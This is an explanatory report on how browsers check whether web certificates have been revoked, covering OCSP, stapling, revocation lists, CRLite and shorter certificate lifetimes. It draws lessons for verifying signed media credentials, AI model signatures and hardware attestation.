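# What web certificate revocation failures teach about verifying AI content and AI models

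## What does a certificate prove, and how can it go bad?

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular holder, such as a company or a website. Web browsers have used certificates since the mid-1990s to tell a bank's real website from an imitation. Three newer systems for checking AI use the same technology: signed records of how an image or video was made, signatures on the files of AI models, and signed reports from a processor about the software it is running. Certificates expire, and the organisations that issue them sometimes withdraw them early. Occasionally, the software that checks a certificate cannot find out whether it has been withdrawn. Browser makers have worked on this problem for about thirty years, and much of what they tried failed.

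### From a signature to a certificate

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file, software runs it through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, called a hash, that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating AI models and datasets, describes how the recipient recomputes the hash and verifies the signature against it. A match means that someone with the private key signed exactly this data.

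That leaves open who the someone is, since anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be a bank. A certificate ties the public key to a name. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the standard that internet software follows, bases that tie on the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates and that others trust to check who holds the key. The check can be modest. Adam Langley, who then worked on Google's Chrome browser, writes in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that a CA checks a website by sending an email or looking for a specially formed page on the site. So an ordinary web certificate proves that whoever asked for it controlled that web address at the time, but it is no evidence that the shop behind the address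 is honest.

A browser cannot store the key of every website, so it ships with the keys of a limited number of CAs that its maker has approved. This list is called a root store in browsers and a trust list in other systems. A CA on the list usually signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which is then used to sign the website's certificate, forming a chain.

When a browser connects to a website, the server sends its certificate and any intermediate ones, and signs some data from that connection to prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks every signature in the chain and confirms that the chain ends at a CA in its root store. It also compares the name on the certificate with the address the user asked for, and today's date with the start and end dates on each certificate. The browser can do all of this using only what the server sent and what it already holds,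 so certificates can safely travel through untrusted servers. The standard also includes a check on whether the CA has revoked the certificate since issuing it. This is harder because the browser needs up-to-date information from outside.

### Expiry and revocation

Every certificate has an end date inside the signed data, so nobody can extend it without breaking the signature. Certificates expire even when nobody has done anything wrong. The end date limits how long a certificate can stay in use after its contents become out of date. According to ImperialViolet, that limit was typically several years in 2014.

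Revocation is the CA's announcement that verifiers (any software that checks a credential and decides what to do) must stop accepting a certificate before its end date. Cooper and colleagues give three ordinary reasons: the holder changes its name, an employee leaves the organisation on the certificate, or someone has stolen, or may have stolen, the private key. A CA may also need to revoke a certificate because of its own mistake. At DigiCert, a large CA, the cases that call for revocation within 24 hours include a certificate issued without proper authorisation, a stolen key, and a request from the site's owner. Other cases allow up to five days.

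The 24-hour rule comes from the CA/Browser Forum, the body in which CAs and browser makers agree their rules. Under a ballot published by CA/Browser Forum (2018), a key is compromised if an unauthorised person has had access to it, even if that person never used it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also sets a rule in its guidance, *CA/Revocation Reasons*, for cases where the person reporting the theft can show that they hold the private key. The CA must then revoke every certificate that uses the key, whoever the customer is.

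A revoked certificate therefore doesn't always mean that someone stole its key. In April 2014, the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in encryption software that many web servers ran, led site owners to replace their keys in bulk, though most did not know of any theft. Other revocations are administrative, and Langley complained that CAs mostly failed to separate these from the important ones.

CAs have two main ways to announce that they have revoked a certificate. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file with the serial number of every certificate that a CA has revoked. The CA reissues the list every hour, day or week, so a revocation can take that long to reach anyone. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier send the CA a live query about a single certificate, and the signed answer is usually valid for a few days. If no answer comes, the verifier must either accept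 the certificate (soft-fail) or reject it (hard-fail).

Under the CRL standard, a CA may delete a revoked certificate from its list after including it in at least one regular list issued after the certificate expired. This is harmless for websites, because browsers refuse expired certificates anyway, but when somebody checks a photograph ten years after it was signed, the record of the revocation may be gone.

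### What a time-stamp adds

A website sends its certificate at every visit, and the owner replaces it when it expires, but a signed file keeps the certificate it was signed with. Without a way to tell when a file was signed, its signature would become invalid when the certificate expired, and revoking the certificate would invalidate everything the key had ever signed.

A trusted time-stamp supplies the date. In the procedure of Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, the signer sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority soon after signing, ideally within minutes or hours. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. It never sees the file. Years later a verifier can:

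1. check the time-stamp's own signature, and that it belongs to this file's signature;
2. confirm that the stamped time falls between the start and end dates of the signer's certificate;
3. look up whether the CA revoked that certificate, and if so confirm that it did so after the stamped time.

If all the conditions hold, the signature counts as valid even though the certificate has since expired or been revoked. Suppose a camera's certificate is valid for all of 2025, but the CA revokes it in June. Someone checking in 2030 should accept a photograph time-stamped in March 2025 and reject one time-stamped in July 2025.

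A forgery can still pass if it is signed after a key is stolen but before the theft is discovered. If a thief copied the camera's key in February and signed a forgery in March, the forgery also passes, because the CA did not act until June. Adams and colleagues allow for this by letting a policy set a period in which signers may report a stolen key, and a signature is not guaranteed valid until that period ends. The time-stamping authority's own certificate can also go bad.

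### Six states

This report uses "credential" to mean a signature together with the certificate behind it and the record it protects. A verifier that fails to find a good credential is in one of six situations.

| State | What the verifier finds | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No credential at all | A screenshot of a signed photo, which keeps the picture and loses the record |
| Invalid | The signature or hash does not match the data | A signed photo that someone cropped in an old editor, which left the original record in place |
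| Expired | The end date has passed, and no trusted time-stamp puts the signature earlier | The website of a tennis club whose volunteer forgot to renew |
| Revoked | The CA has withdrawn the certificate | A shop's old certificate, after an intruder copied the private key from its server |
| Untrusted | The signature matches, but the issuer is not on the trust list | The settings page of a home router that made its own certificate |
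| Unverifiable | The verifier cannot learn whether the CA has revoked the certificate | A hotel wifi login page that blocks the CA's status server until the guest logs in |

These six problems can overlap, since a certificate can be both revoked and expired. A mismatched hash should look the same to every verifier on any day, but "untrusted" depends on whose list the verifier uses, and the hotel guest's unverifiable certificate may turn out to be good or revoked a minute later. All six often have innocent causes. For example, a careless crop can break a hash in the same way as a deliberate forgery.

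### The three AI uses

Content credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or editing program gathers statements about the file (which device took it, what edits followed, whether AI made it), adds hashes that bind them to the file, and signs the bundle, called a manifest. The signing key belongs to the device or software, so a valid manifest from a camera identifies the kind of camera but not necessarily the photographer. The checking software, called a validator, compares the signer's certificate with a C2PA trust list. According to C2PA (2025), a CA can join that list by meeting a published certificate policy, and a second list covers time-stamping authorities.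 C2PA expects a manifest with a trusted time-stamp to stay checkable indefinitely. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

A model signature ties the files of an AI model to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher's software lists every file in the model, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), with a hash for each, and signs the whole list. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models it publishes this way. Either the person who downloads the model or the website that hosts it can check the signature. The publisher can sign with a certificate from a CA, with a bare key, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. A bare key has no end date and no CA to revoke it.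 Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates that last only long enough to sign one model, with an entry in a public log so that users can still check the signature afterwards.

Hardware attestation concerns a model while it runs. The hardware signs a measurement (in effect a hash) of the software loaded at launch, using a key that chains back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. An AI server can produce two of these signed reports, one from the main processor and one from the graphics chip. On the NVIDIA chips that *EnclaveX* (2026) covers, the chip makes a new signing key at each start-up and signs it with an identity key built into the device, so the chip maker acts as the CA. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* splits the checking between a verifier, which compares the report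 with known-good values, and a relying party, such as a customer about to send confidential data, which decides whether to go ahead. It lists an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail, which is the hotel wifi problem again. NVIDIA also runs an OCSP service for its attestation certificates.

### A valid signature on something false

A valid credential proves only whose key signed the data and that the data has not changed since. C2PA's explainer disclaims any judgement about whether a file's recorded history is "true". If someone points a signing camera at a screen showing a fake scene, the camera will produce a valid record of the photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that no check can reveal an event that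 nobody recorded.

The signature also doesn't necessarily cover the whole file. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location data in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A C2PA validator displayed the false location without reporting a problem, because the phone doesn't include that part of the file in the hash.

Publishers sign a model's full-size weights, but many people run a compressed copy that somebody else made, which the publisher's signature doesn't cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on the Hugging Face hosting site. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them bit for bit from the record alone. The person who compressed the model could sign the copy, but the signature would be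 just as valid if they had tampered with it.

When a file has no credential, C2PA's explainer warns against judging it on that alone. A file with a bad credential is harder to judge. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) tells readers to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously, which groups files that never had a credential with files whose credentials fail.

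Two cases from Golaszewski and colleagues show why the difference matters. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of signed media passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had altered the file. In November 2025, Nikon revoked the certificate of its Z6 III camera after Adam Horshack had shown how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image. A verifier that rejects every file with a bad certificate would reject Arizona's genuine image, while one that ignores bad certificates would accept the Nikon forgery. When a verifier cannot rely on an attached credential, should it reject the file, warn the user, treat the credential as absent, or accept the credential anyway?

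## Why did browsers accept certificates they could not check?

For years, when browsers asked whether a CA had revoked a certificate and got no answer, nearly all of them loaded the page anyway, usually without telling the user. Browser makers knew this was insecure, but they did it because refusing the page would have cut people off from many honest websites. By 2012, Google's Chrome team had decided that the query was hardly worth sending.

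### An OCSP query, step by step

As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) describes it (APNIC is the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region), an OCSP check runs like this:

1. The website's server sends its certificate, which contains the web address of the CA's OCSP server, called a responder.
2. The browser sends the responder the certificate's serial number and hashes that identify the CA.
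3. The responder returns a signed answer, which is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer also gives the time of the status information and the time by which the CA will update it.
4. The browser checks the signature and the times. It continues if the answer is "good" and closes the connection if the answer is "revoked".
5. A careful browser does the same for every intermediate certificate in the chain.

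"Good" means only that the CA has not revoked a certificate with that number. A responder may even answer "good" for a number that the CA never issued. The answer can also be days old, because CAs usually prepare answers in advance and reuse them. In APNIC's example, Let's Encrypt, the CA that issues the most web certificates, revoked a certificate on 8 March 2022. An answer from its responder on 13 March was valid for seven days. A browser that had saved a "good" answer with the same lifetime on 7 March could have kept accepting the revoked certificate until 14 March without asking again.

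Browsers were slow to start checking certificates with OCSP. The standard dates from 1999, but Internet Explorer only turned it on by default in 2006, Firefox in 2008 and Apple in 2011 (Ristić, 2025, *The Slow Death of OCSP*). In the meantime, CAs got used to receiving almost no queries and spent little on their responders. When the traffic came, the responders were often slow or down.

### When no answer comes

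In March 2011 Langley tested what browsers did when they could not check a certificate's status. For *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), a post on his blog, he wrote a small proxy, a program that sits between a browser and the network. It let connections to secure websites through but returned an error to every status query. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 loaded the page but dropped the extra label it gave to sites with a stricter kind of certificate. Chrome 12 on Windows changed an icon, but Langley suspected that many people would ignore it because Chrome used the same icon for pages that mixed encrypted and unencrypted content.

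The browsers all soft-failed, meaning they accepted a certificate when they could not check whether it had been revoked. One reason was hotel wifi that blocks the CA's responder until the guest logs in. A browser that hard-failed would not show the login page, so the guest could never get online.

Hard-fail would also have made every website's availability depend on its CA. Langley gave the example of Verisign, then a large CA. If it corrupted its revocation database and took six hours to rebuild it, large parts of the secure web would be unreachable during that time. Attackers could cause the same kind of outage deliberately by flooding a responder with traffic, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford to defend themselves.

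Google's responder failed in January 2018, reportedly for about two days. Someone who had set their browser to hard-fail raised the alarm after being unable to open any Google site. According to agwa.name's *Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (2018), most other people would not have noticed, because Chrome did not query the responder, and Edge, Safari and Firefox loaded sites even when they got no response. If those three had hard-failed, their users would have lost access to Google's sites once their saved responses expired.

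Even successful checks delayed connections. In 2012 Langley put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. CAs later got faster, but Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that OCSP delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, argues in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* that warnings about harmless failures teach people to click through all warnings. A browser that checks strictly can also look worse than a rival that doesn't. In *Implement "less strict" OCSP revocation setting*, on Mozilla's bug tracker, dveditz complained that sites regularly seemed "broken" in Firefox and fine in Chrome when the CA had revoked their certificates for minor technical reasons.

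### The seat belt that snaps

Langley argued against soft-fail in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) because it fails exactly when someone is attacking. He compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which may work 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it.

A site's stolen key is useless to an attacker unless the victim's traffic comes to them, because otherwise the browser connects to the real site. Can an attacker with that much control over the network also block the status query?

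An attacker near the user can block the browser's revocation check. Say a thief has a bank's stolen key and runs a fake wifi hotspot in a café. When a customer opens the bank's address, the thief's machine replies with the revoked certificate and uses the key to prove that it matches. The customer's browser sends a query to the CA through the same hotspot, and the thief drops it. The browser gets no reply and shows the fake bank. An employee at an internet provider could do the same, and so could a government that controls the cables into a country. Langley's example was Syria intercepting connections to Facebook.

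An attacker near the server can't block the victim's query to the CA, because the query takes a different route. This attacker might be on the network in front of the site, or might have tricked the company that manages the site's address into pointing it at another machine. In 2011 Langley accepted that revocation would work here, but by 2014 ImperialViolet had described two ways around it. The attacker could save a signed "good" answer from before the revocation and send it along with the certificate. That would satisfy the browser for a few days, which is generally longer than owners take to notice and fix a hijacked address. The attacker could also get a new certificate, since whoever receives a site's traffic can pass the CA's check. If the real owner has that certificate revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

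Ralph Holz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, objected that OCSP still works against attackers who cannot control the user's traffic at its source. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that such attackers are hard to find. The user's provider carries both the website traffic and the status query. Further out, the two may take different routes, but a large network operator there can reroute the query to itself. An attacker closer to the site can probably get new certificates. Langley conceded a few odd cases, such as an attacker in front of one of a site's several servers, when no CA happens to contact that server.

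Holz was right that soft-fail stops some attackers, but only those who can divert visitors and can neither interfere with their revocation queries nor fool a CA. Stopping them would make every visitor to every site wait a little longer. Ristić remarks that one doesn't really hear about attacks with stolen website keys. That weakens the case for checking, but it also means that few real attacks have tested either side's reasoning about what attackers could do.

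In 2014 the website GRC gave a different defence of soft-fail. A user might download a CA's full revocation list at home, where nobody is attacking, and the saved copy would then protect them in the café. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2014) Langley answered that browsers prefer OCSP to full lists, so most users have no list to save. Windows' certificate software did download a list once it had saved 50 OCSP answers from the same CA, but CAs split their lists to save bandwidth, so the user might not have the part with the stolen certificate. He added that GRC's argument was really a case for sending lists to browsers in advance, which Chrome had begun to do for a small selection of revocations.

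Langley made one exception, for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key doesn't need to control the victim's network, and usually won't. The status query will probably get through, so soft-fail makes the attacker do much more work. The same should hold for signed photographs and AI model files. A forger who posts a picture signed with a revoked camera key can't block the queries of everyone who looks at it, so a verifier for C2PA, which also uses OCSP, could benefit more from a soft-fail check than a browser does.

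### Stapling and Must-Staple

Stapling moves the query from the visitor to the website. Every few days, the site's server requests its certificate's status from the CA, and it sends the response with the certificate at each visit. The server can't fake the response, because the CA signed it. One query can serve thousands of visitors, who don't have to wait for the CA, and the CA doesn't learn who they are. The standard for stapling dates from 2006.

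Stapling doesn't stop the thief in the café, who can leave out the stapled answer. The browser then has to ask the CA directly, and the thief blocks that query as before.

Must-Staple, added in 2015, was meant to close that gap. At the site owner's request, the CA puts a marker in the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the page unless a valid answer comes with the certificate. The thief can't get a new "good" answer for a revoked certificate, and an old one expires in about a week. Hard-fail becomes practical because, if the responder is down, the server has days to retry before its current answer expires. It also works on hotel wifi, since the answer arrives with the certificate.

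Cloudflare showed that a large operator could staple answers reliably. Sullivan reports that after it began fetching answers centrally and well before the old ones expired, it stapled a valid answer on over 99.9% of connections. Some CAs made this harder. One CA's answers were valid for an hour, and it published each new answer only as the last one expired. At another, about one query in six failed because a few responders behind a shared address were broken.

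### What the 2018 study found

In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues tested CAs, browsers and web servers. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, they used machines in Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul to query 536 OCSP responders every hour about 14,634 certificates.

None of the six places had an hour in which every responder answered. Two responders never answered, and 36.8% had at least one outage, typically of a few hours, seen from at least one place. In the biggest outage, at the large CA Comodo on 25 April, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not get the status of about 163,000 of the million most popular websites for two hours. In August, clients in Seoul could not reach nine DigiCert responders for five hours, which affected 77,000 sites. Eight responders persistently sent useless, malformed answers, such as a bare "0"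 or a web script.

Browsers that sent live queries and hard-failed would have blocked a lot of sites during these outages. Must-Staple would have been less affected, because the median response was valid for a week and a server that fetched early could have kept using its copy through a five-hour outage. Chung and colleagues concluded that the responders would not be an obstacle to Must-Staple.

The researchers bought a web address, got a Must-Staple certificate for it from Let's Encrypt and turned stapling off on their server, so any browser following the rule should have refused the page. They opened the site in 16 combinations of browser and operating system. Only Firefox on Windows, Mac, Linux and Android refused it. The other 12, including Firefox on the iPhone, loaded the page without sending their own query to check whether the certificate had been revoked.

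The two web servers they tested, Apache and Nginx, also had faults. Neither fetched an answer until the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait, and Nginx sent the certificate with no answer, so Firefox would refuse the page. Apache also kept sending answers after they had expired. If the responder had a problem, Apache threw away its saved answer even when that answer was still good.

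By then, only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates had the marker, and only 100 of those belonged to the million most popular sites.

A site owner who chose Must-Staple in 2018 therefore risked going offline through a server fault, yet protected only visitors who used Firefox. Chrome and Safari never adopted it, and Ristić suggests that poor stapling in Apache and Nginx may have been one reason. Those faults were fixable, since Microsoft's web server and the newer Caddy handled stapling well. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Let's Encrypt said it was dropping Must-Staple because of missing browser support and the risk of downtime from popular web servers.

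### Telling the CA which sites people visit

A CA that receives an OCSP query learns that someone at a particular internet address is opening a particular website, because it knows which site the certificate's serial number belongs to. Browsers typically send these queries unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too. Ristić points out that someone who intercepted the queries to just a couple of large CAs would have a good idea of which sites people at each internet address visit. He also notes that ordinary secure connections reveal the site's name to people along the route, though these names would be harder to collect in bulk.

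Let's Encrypt didn't keep these records. But in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Josh Aas writes that a CA could keep them by accident, or a legal order could force it to collect them. Stapling avoids the problem only on sites that use it, and in April 2018 roughly 35% of the popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP did.

### The end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

Until 2024, CAs had to run OCSP whether or not browsers used it. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional and CRLs required, starting in March 2024. Microsoft made the same change in October 2024 to its rules for the CAs that Windows accepts.

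Let's Encrypt then shut its service down in stages. It stopped giving Must-Staple certificates to new customers on 30 January 2025, left the responder's address out of new certificates from 7 May, and turned the responders off on 6 August, after every certificate with the old address had expired. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. The other was cost and complexity. At its peak in early 2025 the service handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Google's own CA adds in its notice *April 2025* (2025) that signing OCSP answers uses capacity a CA needs when it has to replace many certificates quickly.

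Chrome stopped most queries in 2012, and Edge followed in 2018, according to *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022). Until version 106, both kept a soft-fail check for the stricter type of certificate, where the CA also verifies the organisation behind the site. APNIC's comparison of April 2026 lists Firefox and Safari as still sending queries, but Mozilla dropped OCSP in Firefox 142 (2025) for certificates where the CA has checked only who controls the web address.

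Safari's handling of revoked certificates is less clear. After Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service, a user in the Apple Developer Forums thread *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs* found that Safari loaded a test site with a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked it. That would make sense if Safari had been relying on OCSP, but an Apple engineer declined to explain.

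Several CAs still run OCSP responders. DigiCert said in June 2026 that a change to its revocation lists had not affected its OCSP services, and GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) records a fault in its service in March 2026. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, announced in *October 2025* (2025) that it had postponed removing OCSP to 1 May 2026 after users asked for more time. It still listed OCSP on its status page on 5 December 2026, which fits a plan that covered most but not all of its certificates. HARICA, a Greek academic CA, stopped including the OCSP address in certificates by default in March 2026 and expects to close its responders for websites by May 2027.

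Other software can still depend on OCSP without anyone realising. On 23 May 2025, a CA called Certainly stopped putting the OCSP address in its new certificates, after updating every system it believed used the address. According to Certainly's *Sample Websites Unavailable* (2025), the program behind its test websites restarted the next day, looked for the missing address and crashed repeatedly, which kept the sites offline.

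## What replaced live checks on the web?

Browser makers now send revocation data to browsers ahead of time, so a thief who controls a café's wifi has no status query to block. The data comes from certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which predate OCSP and which Firefox and Chrome had largely stopped downloading themselves. CAs have also begun issuing certificates with much shorter lifetimes, so a stolen key stops working sooner even if nobody reports the theft.

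### The trouble with revocation lists

To check a certificate against a CRL, a browser downloads the list from a web address given in the certificate. The browser can save the list, but only until the date the CA is due to publish a new one.

To check one certificate against a revocation list, a browser has to download the whole list. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) measured this overhead in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They used 74 scans of the whole IPv4 internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, to identify about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. They also downloaded the 2,800 revocation lists those certificates pointed to, once a day for six months starting in October 2014.

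Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but these covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB, while an OCSP answer typically takes less than 1 KB. GoDaddy, a large CA, had spread its revocations over 322 lists, yet checking its average certificate still required downloading more than 1 MB. The largest list, Apple's, was 76 MB and had over 2.6 million entries.

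CAs paid for these downloads too. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that revocations after the Heartbleed bug added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

The scans show a jump in revocations after Heartbleed, from a little over 1% of unexpired certificates to over 8% by March 2015. Even so, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, a month after the announcement, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so. Other owners revoked a certificate but left it on a server. Just under 1% of the certificates still in use were revoked, including those on remote-login pages at Apple and at the US government's trade.gov.

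A revoked certificate left on a server does no harm if browsers refuse it, so the researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They installed their own root certificate in each browser and built 244 test sites, some with a revoked certificate in the chain and some with a certificate whose status the browser could not obtain. No browser passed every test. Firefox ignored CRLs, and for ordinary sites it sent an OCSP query only about the site's own certificate. Chrome mostly checked only sites with the stricter type of certificate. Desktop Safari and Internet Explorer checked the whole chain, and Internet Explorer 11 was the only browser that refused a site outright when it could not get the status of the site's own certificate.

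None of the phone browsers checked whether a certificate had been revoked. Android's browsers requested a stapled answer from the server, but they connected even when that answer was "revoked".

Liu and colleagues thought browsers should hard-fail despite the risk of outages, partly because unreliable CAs would then hear from angry customers.

### Chrome's short list and Firefox's shorter one

Google downloads the CAs' lists, chooses some of the entries and sends them to every copy of Chrome in a file called a CRLSet. According to The Chromium Projects, the open-source effort behind Chrome, CRLSets exist mainly to block certificates quickly in an emergency, and the process that generates them is not public.

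In 2015 Google capped the CRLSet file at 250 KB and left out any CA's list that had too many entries. Liu and colleagues found 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in CRLSets, or 0.35%. The thousand most popular websites had 392 revoked certificates, and only 41 of those ever appeared in a CRLSet. New entries were usually added within a day or two, but Google sometimes removed them early, typically about six months before the certificate expired.

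In 2024 Google changed Chrome's file to include certificates that CAs had revoked because of a stolen key, aiming to block them within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October that year, Schanck counted 28,669 certificates in the file and 28,575 on the whole web that CAs had marked as revoked for that reason. The counts nearly match, so Chrome may now have most of the revocations that CAs label as key thefts, even though its file holds only about 1% of all revocations.

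How much protection Chrome users lose therefore depends on how reliable the labels are. Mozilla argues that nobody can rely on them, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some owners probably prefer not to disclose a break-in. It concludes that the only safe course is to check every revocation. Mozilla doesn't estimate how many unlabelled revocations follow a theft, so the size of the gap in Chrome's protection is unknown.

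Firefox's first list, OneCRL, dates from 2015 and covers only intermediate certificates, which CAs use to sign websites' certificates. Someone who steals an intermediate key can make a valid certificate for any website, so these revocations are the most dangerous to miss. They are also rare. Liu and colleagues found 1,946 intermediates in all their scans, and OneCRL had 8 entries at the time and 357 by January 2017.

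### How CRLite fits every revocation into a small file

A full list of revoked certificates would have been far too big in either format. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017), who invented a system called CRLite, counted 12.7 million revoked certificates in January 2017. They calculated that these would take up 166 MB in Chrome's format and 2.9 GB in OneCRL's, while CRLite needed 10 MB.

CRLite was originally built from Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, software hashes it to get a few positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look up a certificate, the software hashes it the same way and checks the bits at those positions. If any of them is 0, the certificate is definitely not in the filter. If they are all 1, it probably is, but other certificates may have set those bits by chance.

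Chance matches in the filter would make a browser block good websites. CRLite avoids this because its builder knows nearly every certificate in use, mostly from public logs where CAs submit the certificates they issue. The builder can test all of these certificates in advance, find the chance matches and correct them with another filter.

Suppose there are 1,000 unexpired certificates in the world and CAs have revoked 10 of them.

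1. The builder puts the 10 revoked certificates in filter A, then looks up the 990 good ones. Six of them match by chance.
2. It puts those 6 good certificates in filter B, then looks up the 10 revoked ones. Two match by chance.
3. It puts those 2 revoked certificates in filter C, then looks up the 6 good ones. None match, so it stops.

The browser downloads the three filters and looks up a certificate in A, then B, then C, stopping at the first filter that doesn't contain it.

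| In A? | In B? | In C? | Status | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | | | Good | 984 |
| Yes | No | | Revoked | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Good | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Revoked | 2 |

All 1,000 certificates get the right answer. A certificate issued this morning might not, because the builder never tested it and it could match filter A by chance. Firefox therefore first checks whether the filter covers the certificate, by comparing the certificate's time-stamps from the public logs with the range of times the filter covers.

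### Making the filter smaller

Mozilla adopted the idea, but the downloads were too large for it to turn CRLite on for everyone. By mid-2024, a Firefox user with CRLite turned on would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days. Schanck's design, which he calls a clubcard, more than halved the size of the main file.

Any method that treats all certificates alike needs about *n* × H(*r*/*n*) bits to record which ones are revoked, where *n* is the number of certificates, *r* is the number revoked, and H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). On 31 October 2024, 8.7 million of the 903 million unexpired certificates were revoked, which gives a minimum of about 8.8 MB. The chain of Bloom filters took 15.1 MB. The clubcard took 7.0 MB, which is below the minimum because it does not treat all certificates alike.

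Clubcards sort certificates by the CA key that issued them and encode each group separately. This saves space because some CAs revoke far more than others. Suppose two CAs have 1,000 certificates each, and one has revoked 20 while the other has revoked none. Encoding them as one pool takes at least 162 bits. Encoding them separately takes 141 bits for the first CA and almost nothing for the second.

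Schanck also replaced the long chain of filters with two steps. With 10 revoked certificates out of 1,000, the first step would let through all 10 and about 15 unrevoked ones by chance. The second step stores one bit for each of those 25 to show whether it is revoked.

A mass revocation can still enlarge the file. Schanck gives the example of an imaginary CA with 180 million certificates that has to revoke all 14 million it issued in one week. Its share of the file would grow from 0.29 MB to 10.6 MB. Also grouping certificates by expiry date would reduce this to 0.27 MB, because that week's certificates would mostly fall into groups of their own, and a group in which every certificate is revoked takes up almost no space. In August 2025 Mozilla was working on better grouping for such cases.

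### CRLite in Firefox

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users starting with Firefox 137, in 2025. Firefox downloads a 4 MB file every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, an average of 300 kB a day. The CAs' own lists, of which there are about 3,000, total 300 MB. Chrome's daily file is 600 kB and includes about 1% of the revocations. As the share of Firefox's checks done with CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

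The thief in the café can block the next update, but the customer's laptop keeps the old filter, which already includes the revoked certificate. The customer is exposed only if the certificate was revoked after the last update.

Very new certificates are a weak spot for CRLite. In Firefox's test version, it handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% were for certificates that the filter didn't cover, and 2% came from users who had no filter. Schanck believes most of the uncovered certificates were issued within the previous day or so, and he notes that certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after they are issued. Firefox used to fall back on OCSP in these cases, but it no longer does for ordinary website certificates.

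CRLite also protects only people whose browser has it. In August 2025 that meant Firefox on Windows, macOS and Linux, and Mozilla still hoped to bring it to more constrained devices.

### Letting certificates expire sooner

A certificate's end date protects people in every browser, because all browsers check it and need only a clock to do so. For this reason, the CA/Browser Forum voted in April 2025 to shorten certificates' lifetimes in stages. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 certificate authorities voted in favour, 5 abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

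| Issue date | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The first cut took effect on schedule. The ballot's main argument is that revocation needs several parties to act. Someone has to notice the problem, the CA has to revoke the certificate in time, and browsers have to learn that it was revoked. It says CAs don't consistently revoke on time even when the rules clearly require it, but it calls end dates "incredibly reliable".

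Shorter lifetimes also help when nobody would think to request a revocation. If someone sells a web address, they still hold a valid certificate for it and can impersonate the new owner until it expires. The ballot also shortens how long a CA may rely on an old check of who controls an address. That limit falls to 10 days in 2029, so the seller can't keep getting new certificates based on a check made before the sale.

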